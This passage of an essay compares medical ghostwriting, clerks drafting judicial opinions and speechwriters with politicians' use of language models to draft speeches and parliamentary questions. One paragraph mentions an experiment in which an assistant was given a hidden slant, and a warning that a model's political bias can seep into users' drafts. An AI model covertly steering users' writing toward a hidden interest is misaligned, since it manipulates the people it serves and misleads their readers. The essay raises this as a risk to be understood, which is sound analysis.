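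According to *Medical Ghost-Writing*, this came to light through whistleblowers, court orders, and academics who refused invitations to sign. Hardly any of it was discovered by reading an article closely, and the paper says journal editors and reviewers can't normally be expected to spot ghostwriting. Sometimes the properties of a Word file revealed who had drafted the article, and one writer had orders to replace the company employees' names there with those of the official authors. Estimates of the share of studies that are ghostwritten range from 11% to 50%, so they show little more than that the practice was not rare.

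### Why some ghostwriting does no harm

The table compares four kinds of drafting. The mayor is invented, and the entries for clerks describe general practice, which varies among justices.

| Text | Instructions before drafting | Review by the signer | Who answers for it | Drafter's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's speech | Her decision and main reasons | She reads and corrects it | The mayor, in public | Small, beyond keeping the job |
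| Opinion drafted by a clerk | The justice's vote and usually the broad reasoning | From light to heavy | The justice | Small, though clerks have their own politics |
| Findings in *Anderson* | The judge's memorandum | He changed the draft after hearing objections | The judge, before an appeals court | Strong, because the client wanted to win |
| Article drafted for a drug company | From the company, not the signer | Often little or none | The academic in name, while the company stays hidden | Strong, because the company wanted sales |

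All of these signers could have rejected the draft, and a few academics did. The power to reject a draft protects readers only if the signer has some reason to use it, and an academic who gains a publication for little work has a reason to accept the draft.

The drafter's interest in the outcome isn't decisive either, because the lawyers in *Anderson* were as partial as any drug company. They did less harm because the judge had committed himself to the main findings before they started drafting, and because their opponent, who had every incentive to find mistakes, read the draft. Readers of the hormone articles had neither protection. They also thought they were getting an independent expert's opinion, so they had no reason to discount it as they would an advertisement.

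When there is no opponent, the signer's own position matters most. A mayor who knows what she wants will notice when a draft says something else, but someone who starts with no position has nothing to compare the draft with and may check only that it sounds reasonable. The Wyeth articles would presumably have passed that check, since journals published them.

### One drafter for millions of people

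A person who gives a language model her decision and reasons, corrects the draft and takes questions afterwards is using it as politicians have long used speechwriters. That precedent strongly supports seeing such use as editing rather than delegated judgment, even if the model wrote every sentence. But a model differs from a human drafter in ways that make careless use easier.

A speechwriter who has worked for the mayor for years remembers that the mayor promised in March to keep every branch open on Sundays, and will ask whether she has changed her mind. A model has only what the user gives it. The mayor could paste in her old speeches and tell it to look for contradictions, but she could also type one line and get a finished speech.

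Investigators also have a harder time finding out afterwards what happened when a model wrote the draft. They can question a human drafter, and some medical writers spoke out about their instructions. But investigators can't learn from a model what the mayor had decided before she opened the chat window. The chat log may still be more complete than a speechwriter's memory, and it would be excellent evidence if she kept it and somebody had the right to read it.

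Human drafters have different leanings. A justice's four clerks leave after a year, and even those who share her politics won't all favour the same phrases and arguments. A model brings the same leanings to millions of people's drafts, whether they use it to write or only to edit. Suvanto and colleagues warn that a model's political bias could enter a politician's text and contradict her party's values.

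Rosenthal and Yoon expected delegation to make a justice's style more variable, because several clerks would be writing. But if a justice's clerks all drafted with the same model, her opinions might become more consistent, and her variability score could fall even as she delegated more.

The company that makes a model has a product to sell, and whoever sets up an assistant can give it a hidden slant, as Jakesch and colleagues did in their experiment. People who signed a drug company's draft usually knew who was paying, but someone who uses a slanted assistant may not know whose interest the draft serves.

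The largest difference may be cost. A speechwriter is expensive and needs a briefing, which forces the mayor to explain what she thinks to someone who can tell her when it is unclear. When a draft is free, she can skip this. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written questions to British ministers doubled from 2024 to 2025, and that parliamentary clerks blamed AI. Part of the rise must have another cause, because the 2024 general election closed parliament for weeks and so lowered that year's count. But questions that once took an MP's office some thought now take very little, and departments still have to answer them.

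AI drafting can also help politicians who don't have speechwriters. Ministers and party leaders have always had people to write for them, while a new backbencher has a small office and a full inbox. Sarah Hall, a Labour MP whose speeches Pangram often flags, told The Economist that every half hour saved on speechwriting is another half hour for her constituents. She called AI "an assistant" and not a substitute.

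Many of the heaviest AI users in the Commons first won their seats in 2024, whereas LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* reports no AI text from the main party leaders. The pattern isn't universal, since Allen found AI text in Welsh ministers' prepared answers. Where it does hold, the speechwriting precedent fits badly, because the model is replacing a politician who used to write her own speeches, rather than a speechwriter. She may have worked out what she thought about a subject only when she had to write a ten-minute speech on it.
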